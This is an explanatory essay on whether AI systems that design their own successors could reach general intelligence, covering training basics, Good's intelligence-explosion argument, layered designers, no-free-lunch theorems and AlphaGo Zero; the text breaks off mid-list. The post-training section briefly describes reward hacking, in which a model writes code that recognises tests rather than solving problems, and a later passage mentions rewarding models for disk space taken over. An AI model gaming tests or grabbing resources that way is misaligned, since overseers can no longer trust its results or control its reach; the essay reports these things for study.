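# Could AI systems that design their own successors lead to artificial general intelligence?

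## How AI models are built, and what it means for AI to build its successor

In recursive design, an AI system designs or trains a successor, which then takes over part of the designing. Some researchers expect this to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. One version of the idea is that people should build a system that designs a system that designs the final model, instead of designing that model themselves, so that fewer human decisions limit the result.

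Someone can believe that AI speeds up AI research without believing that the speed-up sustains itself, and can believe both without expecting them to lead to general intelligence. Judging any of these claims requires knowing what designing a model involves, because people have never done most of that work by hand.

### How a large model is made

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers start with an architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that turns an input into an output. Nearly all current language models use some variant of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of similar blocks, where the calculation for each token can use information from the tokens before it. These calculations use billions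 of adjustable numbers called weights. People choose the kind of block, the number of blocks, their width, and how much text the model can process at once. Training adjusts the weights but does not determine these design choices. Before training, the weights are random, so the model produces gibberish.

The next component is the data, mostly web pages, books and computer code. People choose the sources, remove what they consider junk and set the proportions, such as the ratio of code to prose. Older models now help with the filtering and generate some of the training text. Nobody specifies what the finished model learns from the data.

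Training also needs an objective, a quantity to minimize. In pre-training, the first and longest phase, this is usually the error in predicting the next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. This formula, which people choose, contains nothing about grammar or arithmetic, but a model with a low enough loss tends to have learned a good deal of both because they help it predict text.

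Gradient descent does the pushing. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss: how much would the loss rise or fall if this one number went up a little? It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the step size, one step is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

where ∇L is the list of slopes. Take a toy model with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. There the slope is −4.8, and the next step takes the weight to 1.08. It creeps up on 3, the best value, although the procedure only ever uses the local slope. A real run does the same with billions of weights and trillions of tokens. People set the step size, the amount of text per step and the moment to stop. Gradient descent sets the weights, and the model's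 abilities lie in those numbers, which no engineer writes and which engineers can still interpret only in part.

After pre-training, the model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Post-training makes it more reliable at both. Engineers usually train the model on example conversations first and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, an evaluator scores them, and gradient steps make the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the research literature, defines an evaluator as any mechanism that turns a candidate into a signal of quality, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, another model or a person. The survey uses "verifier" only for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness and calls the others "judges".

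In this phase people choose the tasks and the evaluator, but training determines how the model earns its score, which may not be how they intended. For example, a model scored on whether its code passes software tests can end up writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

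The last stage is evaluation. Engineers run the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, check it for dangerous behaviour and decide whether to release it. Evaluation doesn't change the model's weights, but the results influence what the engineers try next, such as a different mix of data or a new source of reward. They then train again, often on a small scale first because a full run costs too much to repeat casually.

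Building a model involves two loops. In the inner loop, gradient descent adjusts the weights, and computers have run this loop for decades. In the outer loop, someone proposes a change to the architecture, data, objective or evaluator, trains a model with it, and judges whether the result is better. Designing a model means running the outer loop, so an AI system would have to take over that loop to build its successor. Anything people set by hand there, from the step size to the choice of benchmark, is a human design choice.

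### What an AI system can change

Reports that an AI has "improved itself" describe very different kinds of changes. For example, a model may generate solutions to practice problems, and engineers then train it on the ones that pass a check. This training changes the model's weights, where the improvement remains.

A model may also rewrite its scaffold, the code, prompts, memory and tools that make it an agent able to act over many steps. Chen and colleagues call this the harness. They point out that both people and the agent can read and edit it, which makes it the most concrete case of a program rewriting itself. An agent can change a prompt and test the change within minutes, without altering the model's weights.

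A better training algorithm benefits only models trained with it later, not the model that devised it, and it takes training runs to find out whether the algorithm is better. Better chips run the same algorithms faster or more cheaply, but designing and manufacturing them commonly takes years. Repeated improvement of scaffolds could therefore proceed much faster than repeated improvement of chips, though it could also run out of things to improve much sooner, because the model inside the scaffold never changes.

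The evaluator is a special case because changing it changes what counts as better. As long as it stays fixed and outside the system, others can check whether the system has improved. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement. They reserve the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also alter the evaluator, which leaves no fixed standard for measuring progress. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they collected, from 2024 to 2026, are about the bounded kind. The count is less informative about AI companies because, as they acknowledge, outsiders see only what the companies publish about their internal practice.

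### How much of the work people still do

AI companies disagree on what recursive self-improvement means. Some use the term for any contribution by AI to improving models, and others only for AI that does so with full autonomy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Self-improvement in the looser sense began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Neither Anthropic, which makes Claude, nor Elon Musk, speaking of his company xAI, claimed to have achieved fully autonomous self-improvement.

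A scale with three levels avoids the quarrel over the word:

- AI assists. A person decides what to do and reviews each change, while the model writes code, filters data or suggests experiments.
- AI leads under supervision. A person gives a general instruction and the AI does most of the task from beginning to end. Automatic tests may supply the verdict on each attempt, but people audit the outcome and decide what goes ahead. Anthropic uses "leads" in this way, and in September 2026 it put 26% of its model research and development at this level.
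- Closed loop. No human proposes, judges or approves the changes.

Chen and colleagues have close equivalents, which they call human in the loop, human on the loop and closed loop. They also describe a finer scale from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which has five stages: people write all the code, chatbots help them, coding agents work autonomously, agents delegate work to other agents, and agents design and train their successors. Chen and colleagues place most published research in the third and fourth stages.

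A laboratory can be at several levels at once. Its models may take the lead in writing code while only people choose which problems to study. Chen and colleagues interpret Anthropic's essay to mean that current systems still fall short in choosing research directions.

A closed loop still depends on human choices. For example, a program that tunes its own code against a test suite overnight, with nobody watching or approving the edits, is a closed loop. But a person wrote the suite, and the program gets better only at what the suite rewards. Many of people's earlier decisions remain in place even when they no longer approve changes, which matters for anyone who hopes that recursive design will escape those decisions.

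### Good's argument

The classic case for expecting machines to outrun their makers comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In an essay that some writers date to 1965 and others to the following year, Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
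2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

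Later quotations often drop the proviso about control.

Most of the difficulty lies between the third step and the fourth, in explaining why one better machine should lead to a whole series. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). He supposes that people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than the best machine people could design. Because people designed it, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that.

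The first round is hard to fault if machine intelligence can be ranked, which Chalmers openly assumes. Later rounds also require that every gain in intelligence, at every level, improves the ability to design, and that the gains don't shrink too fast. Good's premises allow intelligence to rise at each step and still level off. For example, if the first gain is one point, the next is half a point, and each gain keeps halving, the total never reaches two points.

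Good's argument also treats design as something a machine does by thinking. Today, turning a design into a successor model also takes chips, electricity and time for a training run, and often for many trial runs before it. Chalmers limits his conclusion to cases without "defeaters", by which he means disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention. He concedes in a footnote that resource limits are hard to classify, because one could say either that they stop a system from using its capacity or that the system never had it. This question is a large part of the dispute over systems that depend on scarce computing power.

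Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That forecast was wrong, but his argument was only about what would follow if such a machine existed.

### Improvement without a program that rewrites itself

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that AI technology improves through loosely connected research and development tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. None of these tasks requires competence at everything, so one AI tool can take over part of the chip design while an unrelated tool searches for architectures. Each makes the other's work easier, and progress per hour of human effort goes up. The improvement is recursive even though no program alters itself. Drexler therefore thought that much of the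 later writing on Good's idea was misleading, because it pictured a single program becoming more intelligent by rewriting its own code.

Drexler's argument starts from the hypothesis that advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all human tasks. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so advances in AI would speed those up as well. The argument depends entirely on that hypothesis, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that AI will ever manage the more inventive parts of research. Drexler was cautious about the near term. Automated searches in 2019 still needed people to define the search space, the set of designs a search can produce, and he expected that work, along with fundamental innovations, to depend on human insight for some time.

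Drexler mainly offers a better idea of where to look for AI improving AI. A translation system does not need to contain the machinery that built it, and an AI can likewise help build the next model without changing its own weights. This fits what AI companies reported in 2026 fairly well. His expectation that specialised tools would do the automating, with no natural part for general-purpose, self-transforming agents, fits less well. Claude does not transform itself, so it is not a strict counterexample, but it is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic has it leading research tasks.

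### What would count as general intelligence

Some definitions of AGI are based on what a system can already do, and others on what it could become able to do. The common definition, matching people across most cognitive tasks, is of the first kind. So is Chalmers's definition of human-level AI, which he sets at the intelligence of an average human. For his argument, he measures intelligence by behaviour alone and sets aside whether the system is conscious. Good's ultraintelligent machine is also defined by what it can do, but the standard is far higher.

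Drexler distinguishes the capacity to learn from competence. He observes that we call a child intelligent for the first and an expert intelligent for the second, and that we would still call the expert intelligent if a drug blocked the formation of new memories. The two abilities are closely linked in people, but engineers routinely separate them in AI, since a released model can work with frozen weights and learn nothing lasting from its work. Drexler describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and says a whole system of services can have it even if no single program does.

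Suppose a laboratory runs an automated research system in a closed loop. Someone describes a task, such as reading X-rays or drafting contracts, and a week later the system delivers a specialised model that does it as well as a trained professional. The system can do this for almost any cognitive task, but each model does only one. Would recursive design then have led to AGI?

By Drexler's definition, the research system itself is a general intelligence, whether or not the models it delivers are. By the common definition, none of those models qualifies, though the system as a whole might if needing a week to prepare for a task still counts as being able to do it. The system does not meet Good's standard, because it equals professionals rather than far surpassing them. A single model with frozen weights that equalled people at most cognitive tasks but could never learn a new one would meet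 the common definition and fail Drexler's.

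## The argument for placing layers of AI designers between humans and the final model

The argument for layers of designers starts from the possibility that human design choices hold models below what the same chips could support, whereas Good started from a machine that already surpasses its makers. A layer is one designing system in the chain between people and the final model. It takes a specification from above and passes a design down.

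The argument has no standard published statement. Reconstructed, it has six premises:

1. Human design choices cap what an AI system can become.
2. AI designers can make those choices at least as well as people.
3. Each added layer leaves fewer of the choices to people.
4. A layer can be random enough to find new designs and stable enough for another layer to build on.
5. Gains at one layer carry over to the layers below it.
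6. A long enough chain ends in a general system.

The fourth premise describes a semi-stochastic layer, which samples varied designs while rules or selection keep them within limits. "Stable" means that small changes in the layer's input or random draws don't change the intended objective or reduce capability.

The sixth premise doesn't follow from the other five. A chain of AI designers could escape every human limit and still produce a system that excels only at chess, because removing those limits doesn't determine what kind of system results.

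### A search program, a learning algorithm and a model

Suppose engineers want a model that recognises handwritten digits. Ordinarily they would choose gradient descent, pick a step size and train a network. Instead, they write a search program and a test. The search program builds learning algorithms from a short list of arithmetic operations on the network's weights and gradients. Each candidate algorithm trains a small network, and the test counts how many digits that network recognises correctly in images it hasn't seen. The search program keeps the best candidates, makes random changes to copies of them, and repeats. The engineers then use the winning algorithm to train the final model.

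| Level | What people fixed | What they left to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Search program and test | The operations, the maximum length of an algorithm, the way of altering candidates, the practice digits, the score, the computing budget | Nothing |
| Learning algorithm | The inputs it receives | The formula that turns those inputs into new weights |
| Final model | The network's size and shape, the training digits and labels, the objective | The weights |

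With the extra layer, the engineers no longer had to choose the formula for changing the weights, but they had to make several new choices. A supporter can answer that these choices restrict the result less. The list of operations allows gradient descent with any step size and a huge number of algorithms that nobody has tried.

That answer is right about what the search could find, but the search could take decades. With ten operations and algorithms eight lines long, there are 100 million possible sequences, even before counting which numbers each line works on. At ten seconds per test, one computer would need about 32 years to try them all, and a ninth line would raise that to 317. Human engineers therefore make further design choices to speed up the search, such as shortening the list of operations, starting from a known algorithm or using easier practice tasks.

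The test also limits the result. In the toy model with one weight w and the loss (w − 3)², starting at w = 0, a search that is rewarded for speed may settle on gradient descent with a step size of 0.5, which reaches the best value, 3, in one step. On the loss 3(w − 3)², the best value is still 3, but the same algorithm moves first to 9, then to −9, and then further away with each step. For a loss of a(w − 3)² and step size η, each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − 2aη, which is 0 for the first loss and −2 for the second. The search found an algorithm that did well on the test but failed on a problem three times as steep. The engineers could add steeper problems to the test, but they would then be doing part of the design work themselves again.

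### What makes a layer safe to build on

Most software already runs on layers that its authors never inspect. A compiler, for instance, translates a programmer's code into instructions for the chip. It makes many decisions that programmers once made by hand, such as what number to keep in each of the chip's few fast storage slots.

A compiler is normally deterministic, so the same code and settings produce the same instructions. If it works correctly, those instructions do what the code specifies. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper that applies ideas from computer architecture to AI systems, states the general rule that each layer should depend only on the promised behaviour of the layer below (its "interface contract"), and never on how that layer works inside. Engineers can then replace a layer and test whether the new one keeps the contract, without retesting everything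 above it.

Compilers show that people can safely delegate many choices. They are poor evidence that a layer of AI designers will find new designs, because a compiler's job is to preserve what the programmer wrote. A compiler can compile itself, and the new copy may run faster, but it translates programs the same way as before, so repeating the process brings no further improvement.

Gradient descent is already a semi-stochastic layer. It usually starts from random weights and processes the training examples in random order, so two runs produce different models. But both runs usually reach about the same loss, and engineers can rely on that without knowing which weights training will produce. Gradient descent also finds solutions that no engineer wrote, which makes it the best everyday support for the fourth premise.

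Its guarantees are much weaker than a compiler's, however. Two models with the same average loss can respond differently to an unusual input, and a test will reveal the difference only if it includes such an input. More generally, an essay on the blog Computer Architecture Today treats it as an open question how randomness in one layer spreads to the next and what a system can still guarantee.

*(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers* (Bricman, 2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considered a longer chain in which a person shapes a trainer of trainers, which shapes a trainer, which shapes a model, which acts on the world. Bricman calls a level stable if different starting points lead to the same region of outcomes, and structurally stable if small changes to the level itself make little difference. Ordinary training is fairly stable because it works from different random initial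 weights. Momentum, a technique that carries part of the previous step into the next, improves structural stability by widening the range of step sizes that work. Bricman discussed proposals for trainers of trainers but had no existing variations to compare.

Bricman suggested running a trainer of trainers from many starting points and measuring how much the results vary. The engineers in the digit example could run their search twenty times and compare the models that the winning algorithms train. Comparing the algorithms' formulas would be misleading, since formulas that look different may train equally good models. But he acknowledged that consistent results can still be bad. All twenty runs of a search on the toy loss could return the step size of 0.5 that fails on the steeper one. He guessed that good trainers of trainers are more likely to be consistent than bad ones, but he based this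 on the apparent stability of human values across cultures and time, which is weak evidence for a claim about search programs.

Bricman also noted that each new level of AI designers can help build the final model but moves people further from it, and errors may accumulate from one level to the next. A person with limited abilities still guides the chain from the top.

### Replacing the designer at the top

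Adding a layer above the search program would not remove that person, because someone would have to design the new layer. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to solve this problem as a student. His thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), proposed that a learner should treat every problem as at least two: solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. Since those improvements also depend on a strategy, he wanted the learner to improve that strategy too.

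One way to continue is to add more levels. Genetic programming evolves programs by altering them and keeping the fitter ones. Schmidhuber (2017) described his thesis as applying genetic programming to itself, producing "Meta-GP" and then "Meta-Meta-GP". The thesis also proposed applying strategies to themselves, so that a single system could improve how it improves. Schmidhuber conceded in its abstract that his results showed no concrete case of self-reference, and that his computers were too weak to make one likely.

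In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, Schmidhuber later applied the idea to neural networks. He argued that all earlier methods for changing weights had specific limitations because people had hard-wired them. His network could read and change its own weights, including the ones that controlled further changes. It still needed an initial gradient-based learning algorithm, which he derived by hand.

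Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) observed that researchers who automate the search for learning algorithms usually still have to engineer the search itself. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, they tried to avoid this by using networks that started with random weights and rewrote themselves, while a simple rule gave more running time to the versions that performed better.

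Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared the self-modifying network with hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result. The first task was a choice between two levers, one that always gave a reward of 1 and another that always gave 0. The network learned to choose the right lever after about 40 rounds, no better than hill climbing. On the second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, it learned faster than hill climbing and kept the pole up for about 100 steps. They concluded that the rule had selected better ways of self-modifying as well as better behaviour.

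The pole result is encouraging for the third premise because very little at the top was still designed by hand. But these are toy tasks, and people still chose the network's form, the reward and the rule for sharing out running time. Kirsch and Schmidhuber left open whether that rule is the kind of minimal optimiser they wanted to avoid.

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, accepted a human designer at the start. They use "MetaAI" for a "human-seeded, AI-expanded" pattern in which people supply the first system, the constraints and the method of evaluation, and AI proposes and tests successors. They call this recursive self-design if it meets four conditions:

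- Someone can inspect and modify the target system.
- An AI-driven process proposes the changes, so random alterations don't count.
- Results on an outside task influence which versions survive.
- Surviving versions can be the starting point for later rounds.

They also separate recursive self-design from ordinary optimisation with two formulas. In ordinary optimisation, a candidate x changes from round t to the next while the design space D stays the same:

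x(t+1) = Ω(x(t); D)

In recursive self-design, the system S that does the searching and acting changes too:

S(t+1) = Ψ(S(t), R(t), C(t))

Here R is the feedback from results and C is the set of constraints, such as benchmark rules and human oversight. Ω and Ψ are the procedures that produce the next version.

By this standard, the digit search is ordinary optimisation, because it alters candidates at random and its list of operations never changes. It would come closer to recursive self-design if a language model rewrote the search program and the new version ran the next round. The clearest published case that Li and colleagues identified is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. People still fixed the starting agent, the benchmarks, the rule for choosing which agents to modify and the outer loop of exploration.

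### Automating the training tasks

In the digit example, people also supplied the training data and the test. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, argued in *AI-GAs* (2019) for automating much of that as well. He proposed an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would begin with simple ingredients and learn how to produce general AI. Machines would search for the architectures, the learning algorithms and the training environments. He contrasted this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers discover perhaps hundreds of building blocks of intelligence and then have to make them all work together.

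Clune drew on a pattern in the history of machine learning, in which learned components replace hand-designed ones. It resembles Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to win. In computer vision, researchers first programmed whole systems by hand, then designed visual features for a learning algorithm to use, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything from images. Clune expected the same shift in the learning process itself.

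Clune also appealed to evolution, which produced human intelligence without anyone designing a brain. This is good evidence that a simple process can lead to general intelligence, but weaker evidence that engineers can run such a process, because evolution used what he called "unfathomable amounts of computation". His case depends on identifying what made evolution work and reproducing it with far less computation.

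Clune thought that generating environments would be the hardest part. A program that plays Go against itself gets stronger opponents as it improves, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry that way, because the game stays the same. He and his colleagues built a system called POET to change the environment along with the learner. It starts with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. Once the robot does well enough, POET makes a slightly different copy of the course, keeps it if it is neither too easy nor too hard, and gives it to the most successful robot controller. When a controller gets stuck on one course, a controller that learned on another sometimes replaces it and then does much better.

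People had still chosen what a course could contain. POET could vary the roughness of the ground, the gaps and the obstacles, but it could not produce a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. To remove this limit, Clune proposed a neural network that could in principle generate any environment or training data. In an early experiment, such a network generated images from which a second network learned to recognise handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable to people, yet the second network learned four times faster from them than from real digits. This gives some support to the first premise, because the obvious human choice of training data was not the most efficient one. It does not show that real digits limited what the network could eventually learn, and people had chosen the task.

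A more powerful generator makes it harder to decide which environments to keep. Rewarding general intelligence directly would not work at the start, much as giving bacteria IQ tests would not help anyone breed cleverer bacteria. Clune suggested favouring environments where earlier learning helps but there is still something to learn. He presented this as an idea to test and said he had no general answer.

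A more recent proposal faces a similar problem. Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalising from Self-Produced Data* that human-derived training data limits language models, and proposed that models learn by acting on their environment without human judgement or benchmarks. The reward would be a number with no upper limit, such as the disk space a model takes over or its social media followers. But humans would still be making a consequential design choice if they picked followers as the reward.

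Clune accepted that AI-GAs are "not free of building blocks", but expected them to need fewer than the manual approach. He thought, with high uncertainty, that they would reach general AI first, but expected the manual approach to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term because it needs less computing power. The large language models that followed don't fit neatly into either approach, because they learn most of their abilities, but people designed the transformer and wrote much of the training text.

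### The layers underneath

A chain of AI designers still runs on chips and basic software that stay fixed while it works. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that such fixed layers limit everything above them. In his Stack Theory, Bennett describes systems as layers of abstraction, such as hardware, machine code and a Python program, and examines how far down the stack they adapt. Most AI systems adapt only in their upper software layers during use, whereas animals also adapt at the level of cells and organs. Bennett uses "intelligence" to mean the efficiency of adaptation, so his claim that biological systems are more intelligent doesn't mean they score higher on tests.

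His central theorem, the Law of the Stack, counts options. Let k be the number of options that a lower layer's policy leaves open, and m the largest number that any correct policy can leave open one layer up. Then

m ≤ 2ᵏ

If the lower layer leaves three options open, the layer above can have at most eight. If engineers restrict the lower layer to two options, the maximum falls to four.

The theorem resembles the first premise in that a rigid design at one level limits what another level can do. But the limit may be too high to matter, because 30 open options at the lower level allow more than a billion at the higher one. Loosening the lower level also makes more adaptability possible but doesn't produce it. Bennett left experimental tests of his predictions to future work.

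Bennett's layers also differ from layers of AI designers in how they relate to one another, since a chip runs a program without designing it, while a search program designs a learning algorithm. Adding more designers would not change the fixed layers underneath. Bennett proposes letting the lower layers adapt, and he notes that removing a layer can make a system much more efficient, as when programmers write in C instead of Python. If he is right, a longer chain of designers could leave an important limit in place.

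### Evidence that would count against each premise

1. Human choices may not be what limits AI systems. Researchers could hand one choice after another to a machine search with ample computing power. If the results never surpassed the best hand-made designs, the limit would probably lie elsewhere, such as in the data or the chips.

2. AI designers may be unable to make the choices that matter most. It would count against them if they did well at picking from options that people had listed, but kept doing worse than skilled researchers, on the same budget, at deciding what to list or what to test.

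3. An extra layer may only move human influence somewhere else. To find out, engineers could slightly change each remaining human choice and measure the effect on the final model. In the digit example, the premise would be in trouble if changing the practice digits or the list of operations affected the model as much as changing a hand-picked algorithm used to.

4. Novelty and stability may conflict. Suppose that repeated searches produced reliable algorithms only when they rediscovered familiar ones, and that quality varied widely whenever they found something new. Other layers could then build on the results only by giving up the novelty that justified using randomness.

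5. Gains may not carry over. A fair trial would give chains with two and three designing layers the same total computing power, then compare their final models on tasks that no layer had used as a test. If the third layer repeatedly added nothing, or its advantage disappeared in larger models, lengthening the chain would be a waste of computing power.

6. The final system may stay narrow. The evidence would be a chain that kept improving at the kinds of task in its tests but needed people to write a new test for every new kind of task.

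## Human design choices: which ones limit a system and which make learning possible

The first premise is that human design choices limit what an AI system can become. This is plausible for choices that people made only to save time or computing power. But people also build in assumptions that a system needs in order to learn anything, and removing one makes the system worse unless something else replaces it.

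### Why a learner needs a bias

Suppose a learner has to guess a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. It sees that 4 becomes 4, 8 becomes 8, and 11 becomes 11. Most people would guess that 0 becomes 0, because the rule seems to leave numbers unchanged. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits all three examples, if numbers wrap around from 18 to 0 like the hours on a clock, and it turns 0 into 9. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give this problem in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* and count about 288 quintillion rules that fit the examples. Those rules are split equally among the possible answers for 0.

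Nothing in the examples favours the simple rule, so a learner that chooses it does so because of its inductive bias. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined a bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, apart from consistency with the training examples. Gordon and desJardins start from this definition in their survey of how learning programs select their biases. A network's architecture and training method both contribute to its bias.

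The no-free-lunch theorem makes the need for a bias precise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A learner has tried six kinds, all of them bad, and must predict whether the other two are tasty. Four possibilities remain:

| What the two untried kinds are like | Errors if the learner predicts "both bad" | Errors if the learner predicts "both tasty" |
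|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two pairs of predictions also average one error out of two, the same as tossing a coin. No statistical method can do better, because every method makes one of these four pairs of predictions.

The result depends on giving all four possibilities equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible, because the six bowls then carry no information about the other two. They therefore reject the popular reading that all learning algorithms are equally good, but they accept that a learner working from data alone must have some bias and that no single bias suits every possible world.

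Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a version for search, which applies directly to machines that look for better designs. Let f be the function that gives each design its score, let a₁ and a₂ be two search methods, and let y be the list of scores a method has seen after testing m different designs. Then

Σ P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(y | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible function f. Averaged over all possible ways of scoring designs, a method that moves towards better designs does no better than one that moves towards worse ones.

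Real scores are nothing like an even sample of all possible functions, and the theorem doesn't imply that they are. Wolpert (2020) explained in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a search works well to the extent that its method is aligned with the problems it is used on. But he added that knowing real problems are unevenly distributed isn't enough to determine which method to use. That choice also requires an assumption about what those problems are like.

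### Whether another layer can supply the bias

A machine that learns which bias to use is itself generalising from examples, so the theorem applies to it too. Gordon and desJardins describe choosing a bias as a search one level up, which is the job that an added layer of AI designers would do. The theorem also applies to a similar plan that Wolpert considered, in which researchers record how search methods performed on past problems and train a learner to predict which will do best on the next.

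Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in a large population is born with a fixed rule that takes a number and gives a number back. Each day the creatures are given a number, and only those that answer with the same number survive. After three days, all the survivors have answered 4, 8 and 11 correctly. If the original population contained every possible rule equally often, only 1 in 19 of them will survive a new number on the fourth day, the same as if they were guessing. If simple rules were more common from the start, the survivors will do better. Selection therefore can't produce the first bias, though it can strengthen an existing one.

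Testing designs on fresh data doesn't avoid the problem. In the digit example from the previous section, the engineers kept whichever learning algorithm did best on unseen images. Wolpert observes that, over all possible problems, keeping the worst performer would succeed just as often. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend the usual practice. They describe many learning methods as procedures that take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses that someone has chosen to consider. Once the model is chosen, learning theory can justify keeping the best performer. An added layer could supply the model in place of a person, but it would need its own assumptions to do so.

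The assumption at the top of the chain might be as general as a preference for simplicity. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argued that one universal preference of this kind could replace specialist knowledge in every interesting field. Ebtekar and colleagues develop this idea using Solomonoff induction, a method from 1964 that treats every computer program as a possible predictor. The method gives each n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and then combines all the programs' predictions using those weights. If loss is measured in base-2 logarithms, the combination's total loss exceeds that of any n-bit program by at most n bits. A 1,000-bit program can therefore beat the combination by at most 1,000 bits in total, or an average of a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions.

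Wolpert objects that arguments of this type simply assume a particular distribution of problems. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that the bias has to come from outside the data, so the two sides disagree about whether a preference for short programs deserves special status. One difficulty is that a program can be short in one programming language and long in another. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by calling a predictor accessible if a short program can produce it from the information and tools already at hand, including anything the learner can download. They prove that a rival can do much better than an accessible predictor only if the rival's code contains extra information about the data, and that no small program can create such information from nothing.

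This limits what a chain of designers can do by thought alone. The chain can make much better use of what people already know, but it needs new observations to learn anything that existing information doesn't settle.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and approximating it by trying huge numbers of programs would be far too slow. Working systems need narrower assumptions to save computation. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with infinite computing power perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, and they leave open how much of its design is a historical accident. Some human design choices, then, make up for a shortage of computation, and they may limit a system once computation gets cheaper.

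### The case that human knowledge holds systems back

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), known for his work on reinforcement learning, describes a cycle that he believes repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a more general method that uses far more computation.

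He gives four examples. The program that defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones, a shift Clune also cited.

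Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation can improve a program only by adding knowledge, but much more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. He concludes that people should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world. The layered argument extends this advice by having machines find the meta-methods too.

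Sutton's history is persuasive about those four fields, but he chose the examples, and the winning systems differed from the losing ones in many ways at once. The Go programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are a better test because the researchers removed specific pieces of human knowledge and measured the results.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It searched through possible continuations, using one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. The search also used quick simulated games to judge positions. The network that suggested moves had learned from human games, and both networks received hand-designed features of the position.

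AlphaGo Zero did without the human games, the designed features and the quick simulated games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started its single network with random weights. For each position, the network produced move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result. A search of 1,600 simulations then explored the promising moves and produced better probabilities, π. The program played both sides using π until it knew the winner, z, which was +1 or −1. Training reduced

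(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term brings the network's estimate closer to the actual result, and the second brings its move probabilities closer to those from the search. A better network then made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate expert moves. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. In this case, imitating people limited how well the system could play.

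A good deal of human knowledge remained, however. Silver and colleagues listed it:

- the rules of Go, which the search used to work out the position after each move;
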